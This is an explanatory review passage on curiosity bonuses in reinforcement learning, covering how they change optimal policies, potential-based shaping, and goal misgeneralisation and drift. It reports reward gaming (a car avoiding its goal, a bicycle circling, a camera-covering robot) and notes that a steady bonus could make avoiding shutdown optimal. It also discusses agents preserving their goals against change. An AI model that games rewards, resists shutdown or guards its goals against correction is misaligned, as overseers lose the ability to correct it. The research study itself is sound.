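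In the Atari tests, Hou and colleagues added two buttons that only replaced the screen with a random photograph. Their agent's score fell by 4 per cent in Space Invaders, while the agent that had scored highest without the photographs lost all its points. Their agent also began scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for random network distillation.

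The third recent design uses information gain. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, start from the disagreement among five networks, but they also subtract whatever the agent's earlier steps would already have revealed. Their agent plans by imagining about 15 steps ahead, and each imagined step earns:

log(disagreement + noise level − part already explained by earlier steps)

Suppose the networks disagree by 4 about a corridor and the noise level is 1. The reward for the first imagined look is log 5, or about 1.6. A second look at the same thing would mostly repeat the first, so the formula subtracts 4²/5 = 3.2 and the reward drops to log 1.8, or about 0.6. A reward based on disagreement alone would be the same for both looks. With this formula, a plan to visit two different corridors gets a higher total reward than a plan to look at one of them twice.

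Joseph and colleagues tested a new method on twelve tasks, five of them with a noisy television, and gave the agents no task reward. In the three noisy grid-world tasks, agents using random network distillation, prediction error or one of three other methods completed almost no episodes. Agents using the new method or an older one based only on disagreement kept succeeding, and those using the new method did so more often. But in one maze without noise, an agent rewarded for visiting as wide a variety of states as possible succeeded about twice as often as one using the new method, and in a simple task with few arrangements to discover, agents using two older methods finished exploring sooner.

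### Lingering after the goal is found

In all these tests, an agent counts as distracted if it explores badly or scores few points. The closest match to the human maze, where people kept wandering after they had found their goal, is an experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its maze had four rooms, with the start in the top left and the goal in the bottom right. In the bottom left room, the agent's readings included an extra number that changed at random at every step.

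One agent received a reward for reaching the goal, weighted 2, and a bonus from random network distillation, weighted 1. The other had no separate bonus. It learned which situations tend to lead to which others, and headed for whatever most resembled the goal. At first everything resembled the goal. As the agent visited places without finding the goal, they came to resemble it less, so the agent moved on.

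The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the other agent, and kept doing so after finding the goal. In 300,000 steps it covered 91 per cent of the possible combinations of position and random number, compared with 36 per cent for the other agent. It also explored more of a useless extra dimension that it could control, so randomness wasn't its only distraction.

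The two agents used different learning algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lingering was due to the bonus. To find out, the researchers would have to run the same agent without the bonus. Detours can also have causes other than a novelty bonus. When Bastankhah and colleagues altered the second agent so that a patch of floor looked to it like the goal, it often visited the patch on its way to the real one.

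The agent with the bonus still reached the goal in most episodes. It succeeded 90 per cent of the time without the noise, and the noise reduced its success by about 11 per cent. The other agent succeeded 98 per cent of the time without the noise, and its success fell by about 8 per cent. An agent that had given up its goal should have done much worse. The behaviour of the agent with the bonus looks like distraction. Because the bonus still rewards the noisy room, one would expect the agent to linger there somewhat even if its goal had not changed. The conditions under which a bonus changes the best behaviour are a separate mathematical question.

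None of these experiments tested for a lasting change of goal. Bhaskara and Wang scored the accuracy of predictions, Joseph and colleagues counted successes and coverage, and Hou and colleagues measured coverage and game points. To test for one, researchers could train an agent with the noise and the bonus, remove both, and let it keep learning from the task reward alone. If the agent returned to the noisy room twenty times and then stopped, an outdated stored value would explain it. That explanation would not be enough if the agent kept returning after hundreds of unrewarded visits and gave up task reward to do so.

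## When does a curiosity reward change what the best behaviour is?

The agent that lingered in the noisy room may not have been making a mistake, since some lingering could have been part of the best way to collect the rewards its designers had set. Whether a bonus changes the best behaviour depends on the total reward the agent is trying to maximise.

That total normally includes discounting, which means that a reward counts for less the longer the agent has to wait for it. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of waiting takes off 1 per cent, so a point that arrives after 20 steps is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, at the start. Without curiosity, the agent maximises the sum, over all future steps, of

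γᵗ × extrinsic reward

where γ is the discount factor and t is the number of steps until the reward arrives. With a curiosity bonus of weight β, it maximises the sum of

γᵗ × (extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward)

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, point out that the optimal policy for the task reward plus the curiosity bonus may not be optimal for the task reward alone, which is what researchers use to judge the agent.

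### An agent that never finishes

Suppose a robot can reach a goal in 20 steps. Reaching it earns 1 point and ends the episode (one run of the task). Each step before that earns a weighted bonus of 0.02. The building is so large that the robot could keep finding new rooms forever. A steady bonus of b per step has a discounted total of b/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, exploring forever has a total of 0.02/0.01 = 2.

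| What the robot does | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| Explores forever | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The robot gets a higher total by never finishing. To see when this happens in general, let the goal pay G and lie T steps away. Then:

exploring = b/(1 − γ)

finishing = γᵀG + b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

exploring − finishing = γᵀ × (b/(1 − γ) − G)

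Since γᵀ is always positive, the distance to the goal doesn't affect which option is better. Endless exploration wins whenever

b > (1 − γ) × G

which here means a bonus above 0.01. The reason is easiest to see when the robot is standing right next to the goal. If it waits one more step, the goal's value to it drops from 1 to 0.99, so waiting costs 0.01 and earns 0.02. The same is true on the next step and every step after that.

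The rule also means that the problem is worse when the robot is more patient. At a discount factor of 0.999, each step of waiting reduces the discounted reward by only 0.001, so a bonus of 0.002 would be enough to keep the robot away from the goal.

The bonus changes the best policy in this example because finishing the task ends the episode and cuts off the bonus. If the task went on forever and every step earned 0.02 wherever the robot went, the bonus would add 2 to the value of every policy, and the best policy would stay the same. The blog post *Goal Hijacking* makes the same comparison and notes that a steady bonus for staying active could likewise make it optimal for an agent to avoid being shut down.

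The robot has maximised the same sum from the beginning, and the programmer chose a sum in which exploring is worth more than finishing. The post describes the outcome as the intrinsic reward becoming the agent's final goal, which is misleading if it suggests that the agent changed.

Something similar happened in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. The car loses a point at every step until it reaches a flag on the hill or 200 steps pass. To build enough speed to reach the flag, it first has to swing up the opposite slope. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, added a bonus for being far from the bottom of the valley. The bonus helped the car swing further early in training, but the car eventually learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the bonuses.

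### How far the bonus has to fade

Now suppose the bonus fades, so that the robot earns 0.1/√n on its nth visit to a room. The bonus starts at ten times the 0.01 threshold and falls to it on the hundredth visit. If the building has 50 rooms and the robot spreads its visits evenly, the bonus falls to the threshold in every room after 50 × 100 = 5,000 steps. From then on, the best behaviour is to finish the task.

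During those 5,000 steps, the best policy changes even though the task and the learning rule stay the same. An observer who saw only the first 5,000 steps might conclude that the robot did not care about the goal. With a million rooms, the change would take 100 million steps, which may be longer than training lasts.

*Goal Hijacking* recommends bonuses that fade with repeated visits, on the grounds that their sum is then finite. But some fading bonuses have an infinite sum. For large N, the undiscounted sum of 0.1/√n over N visits is roughly 0.2√N, which grows without limit. The robot will still finish if the bonus available at each step eventually falls below what the robot loses by waiting.

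Some bonuses never fall that far. If a television showing static keeps producing a prediction error worth 0.05 after weighting, watching it forever is the best policy in this example, however long the robot trains. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such a persistent bonus can bias the trained policy. They prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero once the agent is certain enough of how its surroundings work. An agent with an information-gain bonus would eventually leave the television and finish the task.

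### Rewards that cancel out

It is also possible to design a bonus that never changes the best policy, even if it never fades. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard method, potential-based shaping. The programmer assigns each state a number called its potential, written Φ, which works rather like height on a hill. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and pays for moving to a lower one:

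bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

If the agent passes through states 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, its discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Multiplying out the second bracket gives −γΦ₁, which cancels the γΦ₁ in the first. The third bracket gives −γ²Φ₂, which cancels the γ²Φ₂ in the second, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only two terms remain:

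total bonus = γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, leaving −Φ₀. This depends only on the agent's starting state, which it can't change. The bonus therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

The same cancelling explains why an agent can't gain by going round in circles. Without discounting, the agent earns Φ_B − Φ_A by going from A to B and loses the same amount by coming back. With a discount factor of 0.99 and potentials of 1 at A and 2 at B, it earns 0.98 on the way out and −1.01 on the way back. The second bonus counts at 99 per cent, so the round trip totals about −0.02. If the agent repeats the trip forever, its bonuses total −1, the same as for any other endless route starting at A.

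Rewarding progress without penalising its loss has led to unintended behaviour. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a simulated bicycle rider whose designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal. The rider went round in small circles, collecting the reward each time it moved the right way, and never reached the goal. If the reward had been based on changes in a potential that rose towards the goal, the rider would have lost on one half of each circle what it gained on the other.

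In tasks that end, the leftover term γᴺΦ_N depends on where the agent finishes. Suppose one exit gives a task reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while another gives no task reward and has a potential of 3. The agent would prefer the second exit. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, so that the leftover term is zero.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the potential-based form is also necessary unless one knows more about the task. It is also safe to multiply all rewards by a positive number or add a constant to them, but any other change can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A bonus without the potential-based form may still be harmless in a particular task, but the programmer would have to check.

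A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect what the agent does while it learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's stored values at the potentials. The bonus therefore acts as an initial estimate of value, which experience corrects.

### Is a bonus for being somewhere harmless?

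A bonus that depends only on the state may also seem to leave the best behaviour unchanged, since the agent gets it whatever action it takes in that state. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, claim that such a bonus never changes the optimal policy, and offer a proof in an appendix. Their bonus rewards an agent for being in situations that resemble recordings of an expert.

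The proof correctly splits a policy's value into the task reward and the bonus it earns, and the bonus part depends only on which states the policy visits. The mistake is to conclude that the bonus can't affect which policy is better because it doesn't depend on actions. Actions determine which states the agent visits, so two policies can earn very different bonuses.

A one-step choice disproves the claim. Suppose the agent can go left, to a state with a task reward of 1 and no bonus, or right, to a state with no task reward and a bonus of 2, and then the episode ends.

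| Choice | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Going left earns the most task reward, but adding the bonus makes going right the best choice, even though the bonus depends only on the state. The paper cites Ng and colleagues in support, but their theorem covers bonuses based on the difference in potential between successive states, not every bonus that depends on the state.

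The appendix also contains an example that contradicts its proof. Six states are in a row, and the agent can move left or right. The first few states give a bonus of 1 on every visit, while the last gives a task reward of 10 and a bonus of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Malomgré and Simoens use in their experiments, going back and forth among the early states forever is worth 100, while going to the end is worth only about 13. An agent that learned perfectly would therefore go back and forth, but they warn that an agent may get stuck doing this, as if a better learner would avoid it.

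In the main text, Malomgré and Simoens add that the best solution stays the same if the bonus decays to zero. The conclusion is right under that condition, but it would then be right for any bonus, including one that depends on more than the state.

### Turning the bonus down

The simplest remedy is to reduce the weight β to zero during training, so that the agent ends up with only the task reward to maximise, but this can work badly in practice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are very rare. The agents used random network distillation, and the weight fell steadily to zero by the middle of training. They did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the halfway point approached and never recovered.

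By then the best policy was the intended one, but the agents were moving away from it, probably because they had little left to learn from once the bonus was gone. Fading the bonus seems more useful in easier games. Chen and colleagues found that fading it generally worked better than keeping its weight constant across 61 Atari games.

A fixed schedule can't tell whether the agent still needs to explore. Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the balance according to how the agent is doing. They start from a constraint, which is that the policy trained on both rewards must earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Nobody knows in advance how much that is, so they train a second policy on the task reward only and use it as a stand-in. The first policy then maximises the sum of

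(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

If the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the policy without it, the method raises α, which gives the task reward more weight. If it earns more, the method lowers α.

The first test used a small map. A goal at the top gave 1 point for each step the agent spent there, and coloured dots appeared in random places along a corridor at the bottom. Because the dots kept moving, the agent kept getting a novelty bonus from them. The dots distracted an agent with a constant weight, and it did worse than an agent with no bonus. With the adjustable weight, α fell for about the first half million steps, while the agent was looking for the goal, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found it. This agent did best of the three.

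In the Atari games, an agent with a constant bonus had a 49 per cent chance of outscoring one with no bonus, so the bonus gave no advantage on average. An agent with an adjustable bonus weight had a 65 per cent chance of outscoring one with no bonus and a 59 per cent chance of outscoring one with a fading bonus. In Carnival, its scores jumped near the end of training as the method put more weight on exploration. A fading schedule would not have allowed that late increase in weight.

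The researchers also looked for the best constant weight in a smaller set of games, but no single weight helped in all of them. Still, the method doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because it relies on a second policy that is still learning. It also worked less consistently with a bonus for prediction error, the only other type of bonus they tried.

### Paying the bonus back

The guarantee of potential-based shaping is hard to extend to curiosity because a curiosity bonus usually depends on everything the agent has seen so far, while Ng and colleagues' potentials depend only on the present state. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) get around this by giving the agent its usual bonuses during an episode and subtracting their total at the last step, so that every policy's bonuses add up to zero.

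In the robot example, going to the goal earns 20 bonuses of 0.02. The method would subtract about 0.45 at the end, slightly more than the 0.40 the robot received, because a later deduction counts for less. Finishing would then be worth 0.82, the same as with no bonus. The method needs episodes that are certain to end, since a robot that could explore forever would never face the deduction. With a time limit, exploring until the end would be worth nothing.

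Forbes and colleagues tested the method in two small simulated worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff. The method stopped the agents from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases they learned faster.

In the 2025 tests, agents with the final charge never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes are long. The charge has to make up for all the discounting since the start, so it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If the robot received 0.02 per step for 1,000 steps, or 20 in all, the final charge would be about 46,000. Each version had only one run, but the size of the charge makes the result easy to believe. Charging each bonus back one step later avoided this growth, but those agents still scored less than agents with an ordinary bonus.

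In 2025, Forbes and colleagues proposed an alternative that changes the bonus only when it would affect which action is best. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action is worse for the task but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, the method cuts the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again. If an action is good for the task but looks worse because it earns too little bonus, the method raises the bonus. In the choice between left and right, it would cut the bonus on the right from 2 to just under 1. Going right would then total just under 1, so the agent would go left.

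The agent can therefore keep receiving curiosity rewards indefinitely, and different actions can earn different amounts. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Early in training the estimates are poor, so one version of the method introduces the corrections gradually. In Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs of each design, this version scored higher than the ordinary bonus. The difference was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.038), and the researchers tested several versions in only this one game.

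### Rewarding what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back the whole bonus at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. In their method, the potential depends on the agent's knowledge as well as its position. The agent earns a bonus when its knowledge grows, and the potential doesn't reset to zero when an episode ends.

Their example has 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and the discount factor is 0.9. Pulling a new lever raises the potential by 1, so its bonus is 0.9 higher than the bonus for pulling an old one. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull has the same bonus of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, so the bonus no longer favours any lever. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still settled on the rewarding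 lever. Agents with a bonus for varying their recent pulls kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that if a potential never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy for the combined reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. This is because such a potential must at some point almost stop rising, after which the bonus can make only a tiny difference between policies.

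This also solved the problem in Mountain Car. The car no longer avoided the flag when its distance from the bottom of the valley was used as an ordinary potential, but this potential didn't help it learn. The researchers then used the greatest distance the car had reached so far, smoothed over training. This value doesn't drop when the car rolls back down, because the car has still learned how to get that far. With this potential, the car explored further early on and learned to reach the flag sooner.

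A badly designed bonus can also make an agent explore too little. In another experiment, the researchers trained a program to learn how to choose between two slot machines. One paid out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, and the program had ten pulls to work out which was better. When the researchers gave it a bonus for every pull of whichever machine had paid out first, it learned to stay with that machine even when it was the worse one. When they instead used the number of those pulls as a potential, the program learned faster than it did without one and still found the best strategy.

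### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees are about the optimal policy, which an agent may never find. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents whose bonuses were later subtracted never found it. A bonus can also distract an agent from the task for a long time while it is learning, even if the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

Many bonuses also change during training, as things lose novelty and the agent's estimates improve. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods and notes that the classical guarantee covers only potentials that stay fixed. Later proofs cover some potentials that change, but how quickly a bonus can change without making learning unstable remains an open question.

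The guarantees also treat the task reward as correct. If a programmer scores a cleaning robot by how little dirt its camera sees, the best policy may be to cover the camera, and potential-based shaping would preserve that policy just as it would preserve a good one.

Finally, the proofs compare policies by the reward they earn and don't cover which goal a network learns along with a policy. In the CoinRun agent's training levels, for example, running to the right-hand wall earned as much reward as looking for the coin, so a bonus that preserved the best policy would have preserved both.

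## Can exploring change the goals an agent has learned?

The CoinRun agent earned points for collecting coins but learned to run to the right. This can happen because a reward strengthens whatever led up to it, whether or not the agent was aiming at the reward. Alex Turner illustrates this in *Reward is not the optimization target* with a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each press makes the robot more likely to recognise trash, grab it and put it away, even if the robot doesn't know the button exists.

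Suppose a robot earns a point only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the building. A robot that wants points, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to touch red things would score the same, so the score can't determine which of them training produces. Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust an agent's policy directly from its rewards, without using a model of the world to plan. The CoinRun agent learned by such a method.

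An agent can only earn rewards for things it tries, so exploring affects what training strengthens. Turner accepts that if a robot happened to press its own reward button early in training, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do, much as parents should keep cocaine away from small children.

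### New rewards on top of old ones

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how later rewards change a learned goal. They trained agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the right object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on a single goal object for 3 million steps, and 96 others then trained for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which was sometimes the same object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

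The agents chose fairly consistently, even though their training had never required them to choose between these objects. The researchers scored the objects using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Agents continued to value the features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and the new feature less, than agents trained on the second goal alone.

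Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a target. In the simplest version, the goal's two features share the increase equally:

increase per feature = (target − present value of the goal) / 2

Suppose the target is 4 and every weight starts at 0.

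| Training | Weight of red | Weight of black | Weight of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After training on red crosses, the agent already values a black cross at 2 because of its shape. The second stage only has to add another 2, so black gets half the weight it would have had if the agent had started with black crosses. In this example the agent ends up valuing a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4, so it still prefers its old goal.

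The full model allows agents to learn some features faster than others. Brown and Young's agents usually relied on shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Without testing, it is hard to know which feature an agent will pursue.

A version of the model that used only the latest goal predicted the agents' choices less well than the full model, so the earlier training still mattered. A version that left out the order of the two goals did almost as well, so order probably had only a small effect. Brown and Young ran each training sequence only once, with one type of network. They note that networks can become worse at learning anything new as training goes on, which could explain part of the blocking.

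This is good evidence that new rewards can change what an agent pursues, and a rest would not reverse the change. But the researchers chose the second goal and rewarded the agents for reaching it. An agent exploring on its own would have to come across a new source of reward, and its original reward would usually still be available. The experiment doesn't show how often curiosity would change an agent's goals this way.

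### When a means becomes an end

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) use the term "motivation drift" for an actual change in what an agent wants, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. They think people change so easily because anything that predicts a reward can become rewarding itself. A person may first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake. This saves thinking through every future purchase, but Herd and colleagues point out that the same process also leads people to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

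Exploring can contribute to motivation drift by exposing an agent to new things that predict reward. But a means such as money becomes an end only if it stays attractive after it stops being useful. A rise in its stored value isn't enough, because under the simple learning rule that value would fall again if money stopped buying anything.

Langosco and colleagues observed something similar in a game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers tested the agent in levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only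 showed how many it already had.

This agent pursued keys as if they were an end rather than a means of opening chests, but it may have done so from the start. The experiment doesn't show that the agent's goal changed from opening chests to collecting keys. The agent also couldn't learn in the test levels. If it could have, it might eventually have stopped collecting useless keys.

Even a slight confusion of means with ends can have serious effects. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove this for a simple task in which an agent waits for an opportunity, goes through an unpleasant step, reaches a goal and then waits again. Suppose the wait lasts 98 steps on average, the unpleasant step has a reward of −1 and the goal has a reward of 100. A full round then takes 100 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.99 per step.

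Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 points for the unpleasant step because it leads to the goal. A full round then appears to earn 105 points, or 1.05 per step, but staying at the unpleasant step appears to earn 5 per step. The agent stays there forever and actually loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

The proof covers only this task. Marklund and colleagues study reward functions that designers get wrong, often by inferring them from people's choices, but an agent whose own wants had drifted in the same way would have the same reason to stop before reaching its goal.

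### When an old goal gets a new meaning

An agent can also keep the same goal but interpret it differently as it learns about the world. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift. For example, someone who believes in protecting pets might decide that cows count as pets. A machine built to make diamonds might start with a definition based on carbon atoms, then learn about quarks and no longer be sure what the definition refers to. A machine built to make people happy might at first help them in ordinary ways, then conclude that forcing heroin on them would work better. An agent that explores can make discoveries that lead it to reinterpret its goal in this way.

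It isn't always clear whether the goal has changed in such cases. The person who starts protecting cows may say she has only discovered what her old principle implied. One could make the same argument about the happiness machine and heroin, but its designers wouldn't accept that this was what they had meant.

Permanently fixing an agent's goals could prevent motivation drift, but Herd and colleagues argue that it makes representation drift more dangerous. If nothing else can become rewarding, the agent values each action only for its predicted effect on those goals. In their view, everything the agent does then depends on how it interprets a few definitions.

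Suppose the happiness machine values feeding the hungry at 10, but only because it predicts that food makes people happy. If it adopts a new theory in which food has nothing to do with happiness, the value falls to 0 at once. If the machine had also come to value feeding the hungry for its own sake, at 6, it would still have a reason to continue. Designers could prevent the machine from reinterpreting its goal, but then they would have to define happiness completely and correctly in advance, which Herd and colleagues think is probably impossible.

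Herd and colleagues conclude that designers face a dilemma. Fixed goals prevent motivation drift but make representation drift worse. A more human-like system, in which many things acquire value of their own, resists representation drift but allows motivation drift, and may also lead the agent to tamper with its own rewards. This reasoning is plausible, but they didn't test it experimentally. It also assumes that the values an agent acquires are worth keeping.

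### The believer who loses faith

Herd and colleagues borrow an example from a 2016 thesis by Pärnpuu to illustrate how acquired values can protect an agent. A Christian loses her faith but still believes in helping the poor. Herd and colleagues suggest she first helped because she wanted to follow God's word and reach heaven. Over time, helping became rewarding in itself, so she still valued it after losing her original reason.

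Losing faith is rather like the devaluation experiments, in which mice pressed a lever for a food less after eating their fill of it. The believer no longer expects to reach heaven, but she keeps helping the poor. Helping may have become an end in itself, or it may be a habit. She may also have cared about the poor all along, with religion only giving her a further reason. Or helping may still bring her other rewards, such as gratitude and company.

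To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to start following believers before they lost their faith. If helping had become an end in itself, former believers should still help when nobody thanks them and when helping takes thought and effort rather than just routine. If they had cared about the poor all along, those who became religious late should have been helping before they converted. Herd and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and report no such data.

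Even if they are right, the believer's goals have changed, because she once helped the poor as a means to something else and now does it for its own sake. The change looks like stability because most people approve of helping the poor. The same process could preserve a harmful value, for example in someone who learned to shun unbelievers as a religious duty and kept shunning them after losing faith.

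### Agents that never stop learning

Seth Herd returned to the subject in a later essay, *The alignment stability problem*, which is about how to keep an agent's goals acceptable over years of further learning, even if they were right at the start. Herd expects a sufficiently intelligent agent with one coherent goal to try to protect it. An agent with several goals has to balance them, and after much reflection it might keep only one. Herd also doubts that an agent's strongest values can protect it fully. They might prevent a sudden takeover by new values, but not slow, subtle drift.

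One reader objected that intelligent people seem more likely to change their goals. Herd replied that many of them change only their subgoals and keep their central goal of being happy. This reply is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of the believer, because helping the poor hasn't become an end in itself if it was only ever a way of being happy.

In September 2024, Herd added that developers would probably avoid the problem at first by building agents that follow instructions, so that people could notice and correct changes in the agents' goals. Herd warned that this approach would put competing groups of people in charge of very powerful machines. The approach also depends on people noticing the changes in time.

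The problem is different for an agent that has stopped learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that shapes an agent's motivations from the process by which it chooses actions. Both continue throughout life in people, but only the second continues in an agent whose training has ended. Novelty can still distract such an agent, but rewards it finds can't strengthen anything in its network. However, a language model can still change its behaviour in response to what it reads.

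### Experience that corrects a goal

New experience can also bring an agent closer to the goal its designers intended. CoinRun is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses CoinRun to explain how AI systems can learn goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

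In the original experiments, Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When just 2 per cent of levels were like this, agents were much less likely to run past the coin in the tests, and a larger share helped further. This approach was less effective in a maze where a mouse-like agent had to find cheese. When the cheese was always near one corner, the agent learned to go to the corner, and it kept doing so until the researchers scattered the cheese over quite a large area.

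In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how much variety an agent needs, using three maze games, including a version of keys and chests. In most training levels, pursuing the right goal earned the same reward as pursuing a wrong one. In a small share of levels, the right goal earned more. In two of the games, agents learned the right goal only when these levels made up about 10 per cent of training levels. In the third, 1 per cent was enough.

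A little variety in the training levels can fail to correct a mistaken goal because the mistake barely lowers the agent's average score. Suppose 1 per cent of levels have the cheese away from the corner and no level gives more than 1 point. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average score may never correct the mistake.

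Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore chose training levels by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

If the agent goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, its regret in that level may be close to 1. A program that searches for high regret will keep returning to such levels, however rare they are. The researchers prove that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst regret will also score close to the best possible in any new mixture of the levels.

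The method's success depended on how well the program could estimate regret. The best version calculated the highest possible score exactly, and it worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. This is rarely possible outside simple games. Another version estimated the highest score from the agent's past attempts. In keys and chests, it did worse than choosing levels at random, because the agent rarely scored well enough by chance to show how much higher it could score.

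These experiments varied the levels from the start of training, so they are better evidence that variety can prevent a wrong goal than that it can correct one. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a more direct test of correction. An ordinary agent, trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels where it was placed randomly, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the ordinary agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent kept learning in the new levels without any reward information and learned to go back for coins it would otherwise have missed.

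Correcting a goal may still be harder than preventing the mistake. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents still valued features of their first goal after millions of steps of training on another. The second stage of the maze training rewarded a different object, whereas the varied CoinRun levels continued to reward the coin. This probably explains why new experience changed the goal in the mazes but corrected it in CoinRun. Variety helps only if the reward is still right in the new situations, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. A novelty bonus doesn't ensure this, because it rewards unfamiliar things whether or not they help with the task.

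### Learning to stay away

An agent might also avoid experiences that would change its goals. In Turner's example, the trash-collecting robot eventually understands that pressing its reward button would make it want to press the button again. It would then stop putting trash away, which it currently cares about, so it decides not to press the button. Turner thinks people avoid some addictive pleasures for the same reason.

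Turner argues that this doesn't conflict with mathematical proofs that certain learning methods always find the policy with the most reward, because those proofs don't apply to agents in the real world. An agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so a realistic agent leaves many actions untried, including some that would be very rewarding.

Avoidance could also come from experience. Some writers discussing Turner's essay have suggested that people dislike noticing that their values have changed for the worse, so they may learn to be curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime. Others reply that an agent in a varied world often earns rewards by trying new things, so training could instead strengthen a general habit of experimenting. Neither side offers experimental evidence. Researchers could test the idea by letting agents like Brown and Young's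 choose between mazes, some of which would retrain them to pursue a different object, and checking whether the agents learned to avoid those mazes.

An agent can learn this kind of caution only if it notices that its values have changed and still cares about what it has lost. If its values had changed completely, it would judge the change by its new values and might see nothing wrong. Slow drift would also be hard to notice.

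Caution about exploring would protect a wrong goal as well as a right one. If the CoinRun agent had avoided every level that might change its behaviour, it would never have learned that the goal was to reach the coin.

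## Would a capable agent keep its curiosity, and guard its goals against it?

Turner's robot decides not to press its own reward button because it foresees that pressing it would change what it wants. Any agent that can plan and understands its own workings could likewise foresee and avoid experiences that would change its goals as it explores. It might also work out that it can explore well without being curious.

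### Judging the future by present goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. His reasoning, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues summarise it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), is that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self is still working towards it.

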